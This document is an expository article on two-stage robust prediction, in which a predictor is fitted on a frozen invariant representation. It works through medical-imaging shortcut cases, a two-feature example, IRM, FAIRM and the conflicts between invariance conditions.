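# Two-stage robust prediction: fitting a predictor on a frozen invariant representation, and when it is the best predictor in every domain

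## Predicting in new domains by training in two stages

Two-stage robust prediction is a machine learning method for building predictors that keep working in domains their training data did not come from. In the first stage, a developer learns a function that turns each raw input into features, and tries to make it discard whatever varies unreliably between domains. In the second stage, the developer freezes that function and fits an ordinary predictor to the features. The developer hopes the predictor cannot depend on the unreliable parts of the input because it never receives them.

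Retinal screening in Thailand illustrates what can vary between domains. Google Health put a deep-learning system into 11 Thai clinics to screen people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the blood vessels in the retina that can cause blindness. A nurse photographs the patient's eye, and the system estimates from the photograph whether the disease is present. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed the nurses, and found that clinics short of resources had difficulty producing images that met the system's quality thresholds. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reported after eight months of visits that lighting differed from clinic to clinic. Wang and Veitch (2022), who use the deployment as their running example in *The Causal Structure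 of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, add worn cameras and inconsistent use of the eye drops that dilate the pupil. All of these alter the photograph without affecting how ill the patient is.

Most of the trouble in those clinics came from rejected images. The developers had trained the system on high-quality scans and set it to reject poor ones, and it rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. The system has a good record on the images it accepts. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial at nine Thai sites from December 2018 to March 2020, in which the system's accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7%, against 93.5% for the retina specialists who re-read the images. Rejections remain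 common. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that the system called 20.9% of photographs ungradable for retinopathy, while human graders called 13.1% ungradable. The Thai case is therefore good evidence that sites differ, but rather weak evidence that these differences can make a model confidently wrong. The quality filter probably stops some of the worst images before they reach the diagnosis, but with extra referrals as a result.

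For a model to be confidently wrong, a nuisance must also happen to predict the label. Wang and Veitch suggest that, in the retinal case, staff might leave the room light on more often for patients with worse eyesight. Brightness would then help predict the disease, and a model trained on data from several such clinics would use it. In a clinic where staff had different habits, brightness would mislead the model.

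In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained an image-recognition network on chest X-rays pooled from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested it on a third, in Indiana. They scored it by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia receives a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The network scored 0.931 on new images from the two training systems and 0.815 in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%), and a network could identify which of the two systems an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. A rule that ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the combined data. The jointly trained network scored only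 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, so a good part of its 0.931 must have come from distinguishing the hospitals.

Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each site. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its internal test data. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one site as at the other, the network did better on the internal test data, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. A more recent paper, *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, shows the same mechanism in cancer images. When the training data include only one of two lung cancers from a given centre, errors on that cancer at that centre nearly vanish, while errors on the other cancer there increase. The networks learn to associate artefacts peculiar to the centre with the only label that appeared alongside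 them in training.

### The pipeline

A domain, which many papers call an "environment", is a setting in which data arise, such as a hospital or a camera site. Formally, it is a joint distribution Pₑ(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y, where e indexes the domain. Because the distribution is joint, two clinics with identical cameras but different rates of disease are different domains.

A predictor f turns an input into a prediction, and a loss function ℓ scores that prediction against the true label. The risk of f in domain e is its expected loss there:

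Rₑ(f) = Eₑ[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

If ℓ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the risk is the error rate. Pooled training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the f with the lowest average risk over the K training domains, (1/K) Σₑ Rₑ(f), estimated from samples. Combining all the data into one dataset gives the same objective if the domains are of equal size; otherwise larger domains count for more. Because ERM minimises only the average, a feature that predicts very well in one hospital and moderately in another can beat a feature that predicts fairly well in both. ERM does not use the record of which domain each example came from.

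The two-stage pipeline splits the predictor f into a representation φ, which maps an input X to features φ(X), and a head w, which maps those features to a prediction.

1. Gather labelled examples from the training domains, recording the domain of each.
2. Choose φ using these data, under some criterion meant to keep what is stable across domains and drop what is not.
3. Freeze φ.
4. Fit the head by pooled training on the frozen features: ŵ minimises (1/K) Σₑ Rₑ(w∘φ), where w∘φ means "apply φ, then w".
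5. In a new domain, predict ŵ(φ(x)) for each input x, and change nothing.

Wang and Veitch describe the procedure in nearly these terms, and Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, call it a common strategy. Step 4 is the same pooled training that caused the pneumonia network's problems, so any protection has to come from step 2.

One laboratory may run every step, but often a company or research group trains a large general-purpose encoder and releases it for hospitals or other users to fit their own heads. The encoder's developers may have used quite different data and no invariance criterion. This is already the practice in pathology, where frozen representations are not always invariant. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) fitted simple classifiers on ten publicly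 available encoders for tissue images, using 2,000 image patches from five cancer types and five medical centres. With the encoder Phikon-v2, a linear classifier identified the cancer type 83% of the time and the medical centre 99.3% of the time. They also examined the neighbouring training images that led to each wrong answer. If the features contained no information about the centre, about a fifth of those images would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For the closest such neighbours under Phikon-v2, the figure was above 95%. Every head fitted on such an encoder starts with the same weakness. *SHORTKIT-ML* gives this as a reason for concern about pretrained models in medicine, because a shortcut in the shared representation can spread to many downstream tasks.

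Freezing φ is convenient because the head is small enough for a clinic to fit with modest data and hardware, and many clinics can share one encoder. A stronger reason is that if the second stage could change φ, it would amount to pooled training from a new starting point, and φ could again encode anything that predicts the label in the pool, including site cues. Freezing also preserves guarantees about φ, since a test or proof for that function no longer applies once its weights change.

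The experimental evidence for freezing itself is weaker than the argument for it. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) compares a method trained on frozen features with fine-tuned variants of the same underlying model. The frozen-feature method did better on every dataset, but one of the fine-tuned variants also kept the encoder frozen and tuned only the later layers, so freezing the encoder was not enough to produce the advantage.

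Having different people control the two stages also affects how φ should be evaluated. Several heads can tie for the lowest training risk, because the training data don't constrain a head's predictions on feature values that never occur in them, and the maker of φ doesn't choose among these heads. Ruan and colleagues therefore score a representation by its worst case. For each pair of a source and a target domain, they take the heads that are optimal on the source and find the one with the highest risk on the target. They then average that risk over the pairs. This standard is demanding, but it seems right for anyone who publishes an encoder without controlling which heads others train on it.

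### With and without data from the new domain

The pipeline as stated uses no data from the domain where the predictor will be used, a setting called domain generalisation. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, a survey by Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), defines it as learning from one or several related domains to minimise error on a test domain that is inaccessible during training. In the survey's opening example, a classifier learns from sketches, cartoons and paintings and is tested on photographs. In domain adaptation, the developer also has data from the target domain, typically inputs without labels. A retinal system would need domain generalisation to be ready for a clinic that opens next month, but could use domain adaptation if the developer had a few weeks of photographs from that clinic, even though no specialist had graded them yet.

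Training without target data is still a standard setting in 2026. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) starts from it, with a feature extractor, a classifier and an average risk over K source domains. In this setting, the developer depends on whatever the training domains have in common. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) points out that this is dangerous because structure shared by all the training domains often mixes the real content of an image with spurious correlations.

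### An example with two features

A very small model lets us calculate exactly how pooled training fails. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) introduced this kind of model, with different numbers, as an abstraction of Colored-MNIST. In that test, handwritten digits are tinted red or green, and the correlation between tint and label reverses after training.

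The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has two features, c and s, each also +1 or −1. The stable feature c equals y with probability 0.8 in every domain. The unstable feature s equals y with probability 0.95 in the first training domain, 0.85 in the second, and 0.1 in deployment. The two training domains are equal in size, and within each domain c and s are independent given y. Here c could represent an imperfect reading of the blood vessels, and s the room light.

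In the pooled training data s equals y with probability (0.95 + 0.85)/2 = 0.9. Because c behaves identically in both domains, pooling them creates no new dependence between c and s given y, and Bayes' rule lets the two pieces of evidence add up:

ln [P(y = +1 | c, s) / P(y = −1 | c, s)] = c·ln(0.8/0.2) + s·ln(0.9/0.1) = c·ln 4 + s·ln 9

The pooled predictor's yes-or-no answer always matches s, because the weight on s (ln 9, about 2.20) is larger than the weight on c (ln 4, about 1.39). The value of c changes only the predictor's confidence. When the two features disagree, the predictor gives s a probability of 9/13, or about 69%.

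Now let φ(c, s) = c. A head fitted on φ gives log-odds of c·ln 4, whether it is fitted on the first training domain, the second, or both. The table compares the two predictors by accuracy and by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true label.

| Domain | Pooled training on (c, s): accuracy | Log loss | Head on c alone: accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
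| Training 1 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Training 2 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Deployment | 0.10 | 1.51 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The pooled predictor scores 0.9 on average in training and 0.1 in deployment. In deployment it does much worse than guessing 50% every time, which would give a log loss of 0.69. Kamath and colleagues find the same pattern with different numbers. Once the tint reverses, their pooled predictor is wrong 90% of the time, and its squared loss is 0.985, compared with 0.5 for a constant prediction of zero.

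Ordinary validation would not have caught this. The pooled predictor beats the head on c by ten points on fresh data from the two training domains, so a developer relying on that comparison would choose the wrong predictor. The warning sign appears only when the domains are examined separately, because c matches y equally often in both, while the rate at which s matches y drops from 0.95 to 0.85. Step 2 of the pipeline is designed to use such differences.

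Unlabelled data from the deployment domain would reveal that something had changed, but not which feature had changed. The change would be visible because c and s agree in 74% of the pooled training examples and in only 26% of deployment examples. But if s had stayed at 0.9 and c had fallen to 0.2, the two features would also agree 26% of the time, and the unlabelled data would look exactly the same. Deciding which feature to distrust therefore requires an assumption about which relationship stays the same across domains.

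The example assumes that the stable feature is a separate coordinate, that its relation to y is exactly constant, that both of its values occur in every domain, and that the two labels stay equally common. None of this is guaranteed for a photograph of a retina. What must be true of φ, the training data and the domains for the head fitted in step 4 to be the best one in every domain?

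## What it means for a predictor to be best in every domain

Researchers use at least four standards for calling a predictor "best in every domain", and a predictor can meet one but fail another. Let 𝓔 be the set of domains where the predictor may have to work, including the training domains, and let supₑ be the largest value over 𝓔.

1. A head w is head-optimal everywhere if no other head on the same representation has lower risk in any domain: Rₑ(w∘φ) = minᵥ Rₑ(v∘φ) for every e in 𝓔.
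2. A predictor f is Bayes-optimal everywhere if it matches the Bayes predictor of every domain, meaning the predictor with the lowest possible risk there given the full input: Rₑ(f) = min_g Rₑ(g) for every e in 𝓔.
3. A predictor f is worst-case optimal if no other predictor has a lower risk in its own worst domain: supₑ Rₑ(f) = min_g supₑ Rₑ(g).
4. A predictor f is an optimal risk-invariant predictor if it belongs to the set 𝓕 of predictors whose risk is equal in all domains, and is the best of them: Rₑ(f) = min Rₑ(g) over g in 𝓕, for every e in 𝓔. This definition comes from Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*.

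Bayes-optimality everywhere implies both head-optimality everywhere and worst-case optimality. None of the other implications holds without further assumptions.

### The two-feature example under each standard

In the earlier example, the domains differ only in q, the rate at which the unstable feature s matches the label y. This rate is 0.95 and 0.85 in the two training domains and 0.1 in deployment. The head on c is head-optimal in all three domains because the best way to use c is the same in each.

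It is not Bayes-optimal in every domain. A predictor that was also told the domain would score 0.95 and 0.85 in training by following s, and 0.9 in deployment by predicting the opposite of s. No single function of c and s can do this, so no predictor that sees only c and s can be Bayes-optimal in every domain here.

To check the other two standards, take any predictor f. Let L₁ be its expected loss when s equals y, and L₀ its expected loss when s differs from y. Its risk in a domain with matching rate q is

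R_q(f) = q·L₁ + (1 − q)·L₀

At q = 0.5, s is a coin flip, so no predictor can have a log loss below 0.50, the loss of the head on c. If the first training domain has weight 8/17 and deployment has weight 9/17, the average matching rate is 0.5. The weighted average of f's two risks is then at least 0.50, so f must have a risk of at least 0.50 in one of the two domains. The head on c has a risk of 0.50 in every domain, so it is worst-case optimal. It is also the optimal risk-invariant predictor. Any f with equal risk at two different values of q must have L₁ = L₀, so it has the same risk at q = 0.5, where the risk is at least 0.50.

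| Predictor | Accuracy, training 1 | Accuracy, training 2 | Accuracy, deployment | Standards met over the three domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head on c | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Head-optimal, worst-case optimal, optimal risk-invariant |
| Always predict s | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | None |
| Constant 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Head-optimal |
| Separate best predictor for each domain | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 | Sets the Bayes standard, but is not a single predictor |

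If 𝓔 contains only the two training domains, the head on c is still the optimal risk-invariant predictor but no longer worst-case optimal, because following s gives at least 0.85 in both. A claim of worst-case optimality therefore means little without a stated family of domains.

### Why φ must also keep information about the label

The table includes the constant predictor because a predictor can easily achieve head-optimality in every domain by discarding all information about the input. If φ(x) = 0 for every input, a head can only output one number. When label frequencies are the same in every domain, the best number is also the same, so one head is optimal on this representation in every domain even though its predictions are useless.

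So head-optimality needs a second requirement. Among the representations on which one head is optimal in every domain, φ should keep as much information about the label as possible. One measure of this is the mutual information I(Y; φ(X)), the amount by which the features lower the best achievable log loss. In the example, it is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19 for c and zero for the constant.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a first-stage method that seeks a representation on which one head is optimal in all training domains at once. Its objective is to minimise the total training risk Σₑ Rₑ(w∘φ) over heads w and those representations φ that meet this invariance requirement.

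The choice can affect the error substantially even when every feature is stable. *FAIRM* (Li and Zhang, 2024) gives the example y = x₁ + x₂ + noise, where x₁, x₂ and the noise are independent with variance 1 in every domain. The empty set, x₁ alone, x₂ alone and the pair are all invariant, with squared errors of 3, 2, 2 and 1. A method that kept only the features common to every invariant set would keep none of them and have a squared error of 3.

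### When head-optimality gives the lowest worst-case risk

The basic theorem is in Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*. It assumes that for some subset S of the input features, the distribution of Y given X_S is the same in all training domains and in the test domain. We can check this assumption across the training domains, but training data can't show whether it holds in the test domain. The main version also assumes a linear relation between X_S and Y, but a more general version in the appendix does not. The theorem states that f_S, the conditional mean of Y given X_S, has the lowest worst-case squared error over all distributions that share this conditional distribution, subject to a technical condition on densities.

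The proof is short. Let X_N be the discarded features, and take any rival predictor f and any domain Q in the family.

1. Construct a domain P in which X_S and Y have the same joint distribution as in Q, but X_N is independent of both.
2. P has the required distribution of Y given X_S, so P is also in the family.
3. In P the discarded features are pure noise, so the rival cannot beat f_S: R_P(f) ≥ R_P(f_S).
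4. The risk of f_S depends only on X_S and Y, so R_P(f_S) = R_Q(f_S).

The rival's worst-case risk is therefore at least R_Q(f_S) for every Q, and so at least the worst-case risk of f_S. This argument depends on step 2, which requires the family to contain a domain in which the discarded features carry no extra information about the label. (In the two-feature example, a weighted average of two domains took the place of such a domain.) This is easy to believe for brightness in the retinal clinics, because a clinic that always keeps the lights off is such a domain.

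Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also compare average errors, which matter even when no adversary chooses the domain. In their model the unstable feature is Z = γY + noise, and γ varies at random between domains. If γ averages zero, the pooled predictor does no better on average in new domains than the predictor that ignores Z. If γ has a non-zero average, the predictor that ignores Z has the lower average error only when γ varies enough.

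Toyota and Fukumizu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, extend the worst-case theorem to a representation that IRM has to find. They split the input into X₁ and X₂ and again let the family contain every distribution with a fixed conditional distribution of Y given X₁. They prove that any solution of the IRM problem is worst-case optimal under squared loss if

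- a continuous representation that is invariant across the training domains is also invariant across the whole family;
- the training domains together cover every value of X₁;
- the feature space has at least as many dimensions as X₁;
- the conditional density of Y given X₁ is continuous.

For classification with log loss, the last condition is instead that at least two labels are possible at every value of X₁.

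The key step is to show that an invariant φ cannot depend on X₂. If it did, the family would contain one domain that ties a value of X₂ to a given label and another that ties the same value to other labels, so the relationship between φ(X) and the label would differ between the two domains. The first condition is the hardest to accept. Toyota and Fukumizu write that it does not hold in general and that nobody has found sufficient conditions for it in this setting. They also assume an exact solution to the IRM problem, which practical algorithms only approximate.

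Both theorems use a very large family of distributions, and Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) object in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* that this family depends on S. The result holds for every invariant set, each with its own family, so it cannot help choose between the sets. When S is empty, even the constant predictor is worst-case optimal over all distributions with the same mix of labels. A large family may also include changes that could never happen, and guarding against these reduces accuracy.

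Kühne and colleagues first fix the family of domains. Someone publishes a predictor, and others respond by changing some of the inputs, as when a driver picks a different colour of car to get a cheaper insurance quote. The family contains whatever domains such responses can produce. The forbidden features are the effects of the label that people can manipulate and everything downstream of them. Among predictors that avoid these features, the one based on the most informative invariant set has the lowest risk in every domain. It is also worst-case optimal among all predictors if, for every domain e, the family contains a domain e′ in which the features in the invariant set have the same distribution as in e and the forbidden features add no information about the label once the others are known. It is enough for a sequence of domains to approach the second condition.

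The conclusion can fail in a smaller family. Let Y be a fair coin flip, and let X₂ be a switch that others control and may set based on Y. When the switch is off, X₁ equals Y. When it is on, X₁ is wrong with probability p, which is below one half. The only invariant set is empty, so the invariant predictor always predicts 1/2 and has a Brier score (mean squared error of the predicted probability) of 0.25. Another predictor can use X₁ and X₂ to predict that Y equals X₁, with probability 1 when the switch is off and 1 − p when it is on. Its Brier score is at most p(1 − p) in every domain, or 0.09 for p = 0.1. X₁ remains informative however the switch is set, so discarding it reduces accuracy without adding protection.

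Choosing the most informative stable features can also fail under a looser definition of "stable". *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) considers predictors that use the values of manipulable features as if someone had set them independently of the label. Using all the stable features in this way can produce a higher worst-case risk than using none of them. In an example from Kühne and colleagues, such a predictor has a squared error of 1/4 in training and 3/4 in its worst domain, while a constant predictor has 2/3 in both. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* proposes estimating the worst-case risk of each subset of the stable features and choosing the subset with the lowest.

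### What FAIRM proves

Li and Zhang's method, FAIRM, uses a different invariance condition. For every head u in a chosen class, the averages Eₑ[u(φ(X))·Y] and Eₑ[u(φ(X))²] must be the same in all training domains. Among representations that pass, FAIRM picks the one with the lowest average squared error. Expanding the square shows why this is useful:

Eₑ[(Y − u(φ(X)))²] = Eₑ[Y²] − 2Eₑ[u(φ(X))·Y] + Eₑ[u(φ(X))²]

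If the last two terms are the same in every domain, a head's risk can differ between domains only through Eₑ[Y²], which does not depend on the head. The same head is therefore the best in the class everywhere. This condition is strict. Patient age would fail it if one clinic had older patients, even if age had the same relation to disease in every clinic.

Li and Zhang prove minimax optimality over a class of collections of domains. Each collection must satisfy four assumptions:

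- at least one representation meets the invariance condition in all domains;
- any representation that violates the condition somewhere in 𝓔 already violates it between training domains;
- the variance of Y given the full input is at most σ²;
- the mean squared gap between the FAIRM predictor and the full-input conditional mean is at most ρ in every domain.

No predictor in the function class then has a lower worst-case risk than FAIRM, where the worst case is taken over both the collections and the domains in each. When the function class includes linear predictors, pooled training and minimising the largest training risk are both worse than FAIRM by at least a constant times ρ.

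This is weaker than optimality for the domains a developer faces. Suppose again that 𝓔 contains only the two training domains of the two-feature example. FAIRM with linear heads selects c and has a squared error of 0.64 in both, while the predictor 0.7·s has lower errors of 0.23 and 0.51.

The "minimax optimality" in the title also refers to a result about sample size in linear models. With N training examples, p candidate features and s features in the best invariant predictor, FAIRM's excess risk shrinks at a rate of about (s·log p)/N + 1/√N. Li and Zhang prove a matching lower bound, but they assign infinite loss to any predictor that is not invariant. The bound therefore shows that FAIRM learns about as fast as any invariant predictor can, but not whether a predictor that uses unstable features could do better.

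### Equal risk in every domain

Makar and colleagues derive the optimal risk-invariant predictor from a single domain. In their model, a label Y and a nuisance V, such as the background of a photograph, together produce the input. The label affects the input only through some part X*, which a function of the input can recover exactly. Domains differ only in how V depends on Y, and the frequency of each label stays fixed. The family then includes a domain P° in which V and Y are independent. Makar and colleagues prove that the Bayes predictor of P° uses only X* and is an optimal risk-invariant predictor for the whole family. It is also worst-case optimal, because its risk is the same in every domain and no other predictor has lower risk in P°.

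A developer who has recorded V can imitate P° by weighting each training example by P(y)P(v)/P(y, v). In the two-feature example, where V is s, examples in which s matches y get a weight of 5/9 and the others get 5. In the weighted data, s matches y half the time, so training on the pooled data gives a predictor that does not use it. The large weights make estimates noisy, so Makar and colleagues add a penalty that pushes φ(X) towards independence from V.

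Outside such a family, equal risk can be the wrong goal. Suppose φ keeps c and the sharpness of the scan, and c is right 95% of the time on sharp scans and 65% on blurred ones. Accuracy is then 80% at a clinic where half the scans are blurred and 68% at one where 90% are. The same head is optimal at both clinics, but the risks differ because the second has more blurred scans, which are harder to classify.

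A predictor can also equalise its risk by doing worse than it could. In the switch example with p = 0.1, the good predictor can safely give X₁ a probability of 1 when the switch is off. If it is changed to give 0.7 instead, its Brier score is 0.09 in every domain, which makes it an optimal risk-invariant predictor. The original predictor is never worse, and is better in every domain where the switch is sometimes off. Equal risk is a useful sign that a predictor has stopped using a shortcut, but it seems a poor reason for a clinic to choose one predictor over another.

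There is also no single test on φ that a developer can always use to obtain equal risk. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) proves that any method relying on a single fixed independence condition between φ(X), the label and the nuisance attributes fails to give a risk-invariant predictor on some dataset, even when there is only one nuisance attribute. The right condition depends on how that attribute came to be correlated with the label.

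## Five kinds of invariance and why they conflict

First-stage methods differ in what they require of φ. Wang and Veitch sort the supervised methods into five families and observe that the families' requirements often conflict. In the formulas below, e and e′ are any two domains.

### The five conditions

Augmentation invariance requires φ to give the same features to an input and to every altered copy of it:

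φ(x) = φ(t(x)) for every transformation t in a chosen set

Developers enforce this by penalising the difference between φ(x) and φ(t(x)), or by adding the altered copies to the training data. For retinal photographs, t might brighten or darken the image. In the two-feature example, t flips s and leaves c unchanged, so φ can depend only on c. The condition doesn't involve domains or labels, so someone must know in advance which changes preserve the label. Wang and Veitch prove that if the set of transformations covers every possible change to the nuisance and the developer enforces the condition strictly, training finds the best predictor among those the nuisance cannot affect. However, developers usually can't build a complete set, and a carelessly chosen one does harm if it includes changes that alter the label, such as recolouring a photograph of a bird, which can turn it into a different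 species.

Marginal invariance requires the features to have the same distribution in every domain:

Pₑ(φ(X)) = Pₑ′(φ(X))

Domain-adversarial training is a common way to enforce this condition. It trains a second network to identify the domain from φ(X), while training φ to prevent this. In the two-feature example, both labels are equally common, so c and s are each +1 half the time in every domain. Each therefore meets the condition on its own, even though s is wrong 90% of the time in deployment. The pair (c, s) does not meet it, because c and s agree 77% of the time in the first training domain and 71% in the second.

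Label-conditional invariance compares the features separately for each label:

Pₑ(φ(X) | Y) = Pₑ′(φ(X) | Y)

Methods in this family match diseased eyes with diseased eyes across clinics, and healthy eyes with healthy eyes. The stable feature c meets this condition and the unstable feature s does not, because only c agrees with y equally often in every domain.

Sufficiency reverses the conditioning:

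Pₑ(Y | φ(X)) = Pₑ′(Y | φ(X))

Under this kind of invariance, a given feature value must imply the same chance of disease in every clinic. The worst-case theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues assumes this condition for a subset of the inputs, and one family of methods searches for subsets that appear to satisfy it. Again, c satisfies the condition and s does not, as long as the two labels are equally common in every clinic.

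Head invariance requires φ to have a head that is head-optimal everywhere. IRM imposes this on the training domains, and Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, write it as a constrained problem:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘φ) over φ and w, subject to Rₑ(w∘φ) = minᵥ Rₑ(v∘φ) for every training domain e

How strict head invariance is depends on the loss. Under squared loss, the best head outputs the mean of Y given φ(X), so only that mean has to agree between domains, and only at feature values that occur in both. For a binary label, the mean determines the whole distribution, so head invariance is equivalent to sufficiency at those shared values. The same is true of log loss. Head invariance is much weaker if the loss is the error rate. In the two-feature example, following s is the best use of s in both training domains, so s would satisfy head invariance.

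For a numerical label, head invariance can hold when the conditions on distributions fail. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, X₁ has variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. All the noise is Gaussian, and σ² is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. Regressing Y on X₁ gives a coefficient of 1 in both domains, so X₁ has head invariance. But the variances of X₁, of X₁ given Y, and of Y given X₁ all change with σ², so X₁ fails marginal invariance, label-conditional invariance and sufficiency, respectively. Regressing Y on X₂ gives a coefficient of 0.952 in the first domain and 0.976 in the second, so X₂ does not have head invariance.

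### The IRM penalty

The constrained problem is hard to solve because every candidate φ requires a separate minimisation in each domain. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. They let φ output the prediction itself, fix the head at "multiply by 1", and measure whether a slightly different multiplier would do better:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(φ) + λ·(dRₑ(w·φ)/dw at w = 1)² ] over φ

If 1 is the best multiplier in a domain, the slope at 1 is zero, and so is the penalty for that domain. The weight λ sets how much extra training risk the developer will accept to reduce the penalty.

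In the two-feature example with squared loss, the slope in domain e is 2(Eₑ[φ²] − Eₑ[φY]). For φ = a·s, the slope is 2a(a − 0.9) in the first training domain and 2a(a − 0.7) in the second, so no non-zero a makes both slopes zero. For φ = a·c, it is 2a(a − 0.6) in both domains, so a = 0.6 makes the penalty zero.

Arjovsky and colleagues penalised the slope instead of the distance between the fixed head and each domain's best head because the distance can change abruptly. As φ shrinks s towards zero, the best head can compensate by multiplying s by an ever larger number, so the distance grows without bound, then drops suddenly when s disappears. The slope changes smoothly, which suits gradient-based training. But a zero slope only rules out better multipliers near 1, not better heads of other kinds, so the penalty has its own failures.

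### Conflicts when label frequencies differ

So far c has met all five conditions, but only because the labels are equally common everywhere. Suppose a second clinic has disease (y = +1) in 10% of patients instead of 50%, and c still equals y with probability 0.8. Then c is +1 for 26% of patients instead of 50%. Among patients with c = +1, the chance of disease is 4/13, or about 31%, instead of 80%, so the best head at this clinic would never predict disease from c alone.

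| Condition | s, labels equally common | c, labels equally common | c, disease in 50% and 10% of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation (flipping s) | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Marginal | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Label-conditional | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Sufficiency | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Head invariance, log loss | Fails | Holds | Fails |

No other choice of φ would fix the last column. Let the labels be 1 and 0, and let πₑ = Pₑ(Y = 1). Suppose both labels occur in each of two domains a and b, but πₐ ≠ π_b. For simplicity, suppose φ(X) takes finitely many values z.

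Marginal and label-conditional invariance together make φ uninformative. Under label-conditional invariance, the probability of z given label 1 is some p₁(z) in both domains, and given label 0 it is some p₀(z). Then

Pₑ(z) = πₑ·p₁(z) + (1 − πₑ)·p₀(z)

Marginal invariance requires Pₐ(z) = P_b(z). Subtracting P_b(z) from Pₐ(z) gives (πₐ − π_b)(p₁(z) − p₀(z)) = 0. Since πₐ ≠ π_b, p₁(z) = p₀(z) for every z, so the features are independent of the label.

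Label-conditional invariance and sufficiency together require φ to determine Y. If z occurs with both labels, Bayes' rule gives

Pₑ(Y = 1 | z) / Pₑ(Y = 0 | z) = [πₑ/(1 − πₑ)]·[p₁(z)/p₀(z)]

Under sufficiency, the left side is the same in both domains, and under label-conditional invariance, so is the last factor. But πₑ/(1 − πₑ) differs between the domains, so the equation cannot hold for any z that occurs with both labels. Each z therefore occurs with only one label, and the features determine the label without error.

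Marginal invariance and sufficiency together contradict the change in label frequency itself. The frequency is

πₑ = Σ_z Pₑ(Y = 1 | z)·Pₑ(z)

and both factors on the right would be the same in the two domains, which forces πₐ = π_b. Unlike the other two pairs, this one allows no exception, even for a φ that is constant or perfect.

Under log loss, head invariance conflicts with marginal invariance and with label-conditional invariance, as sufficiency does, because either of these two invariances ensures that the same feature values occur in both domains.

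Researchers in algorithmic fairness call the same three conditions independence, separation and sufficiency, with a protected attribute such as sex or race in place of the domain. *Fairness and machine learning*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains such criteria and how they relate. Shah's lecture slides on fairness give a shorter argument for the conflict between label-conditional invariance and sufficiency, which is that together they imply that the domain is independent of the label and the features jointly. This implication is guaranteed when every combination of feature value and label has positive probability, a condition that fails when φ determines Y.

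The conflict can make a method discard a good representation. Arjovsky and colleagues consider domains that differ only in how often each input occurs, with labels that contain random errors. The whole input satisfies sufficiency, but no φ can determine a noisy label. If the label frequency also changes, a method that enforces label-conditional invariance must therefore reject the whole input and every other representation that satisfies sufficiency. A developer therefore has to choose one condition to suit the problem.

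### Why matching the features is not enough

Marginal invariance is attractive because a developer can check it without labels from the new domain. Much of its theoretical support comes from a classical bound by Ben-David and colleagues. Let S be a labelled source domain and T the target, let R be the error rate, and fix a representation and a class of heads. For every head w in the class,

R_T(w) ≤ R_S(w) + D + λ*

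Here D, usually written ½·d_{HΔH}, is the largest difference between the two domains in how often a pair of heads disagrees. The joint error λ* is the lowest value of R_S(v) + R_T(v) a single head v can reach. Estimating R_S and D from samples adds a term that shrinks as the samples grow.

The proof compares w with the head v that attains λ*.

1. When w is wrong in the target, either v is wrong too or the two disagree. So R_T(w) is at most R_T(v) plus their rate of disagreement in the target.
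2. That rate is at most D higher than their rate of disagreement in the source.
3. When they disagree in the source, one of them is wrong, so the source rate is at most R_S(w) + R_S(v).

Marginal invariance makes D zero, and training on the source lowers R_S(w). But λ* depends on φ, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, and the first stage can make it much larger. It therefore can't be treated as a small constant, even though nobody can estimate it without target labels.

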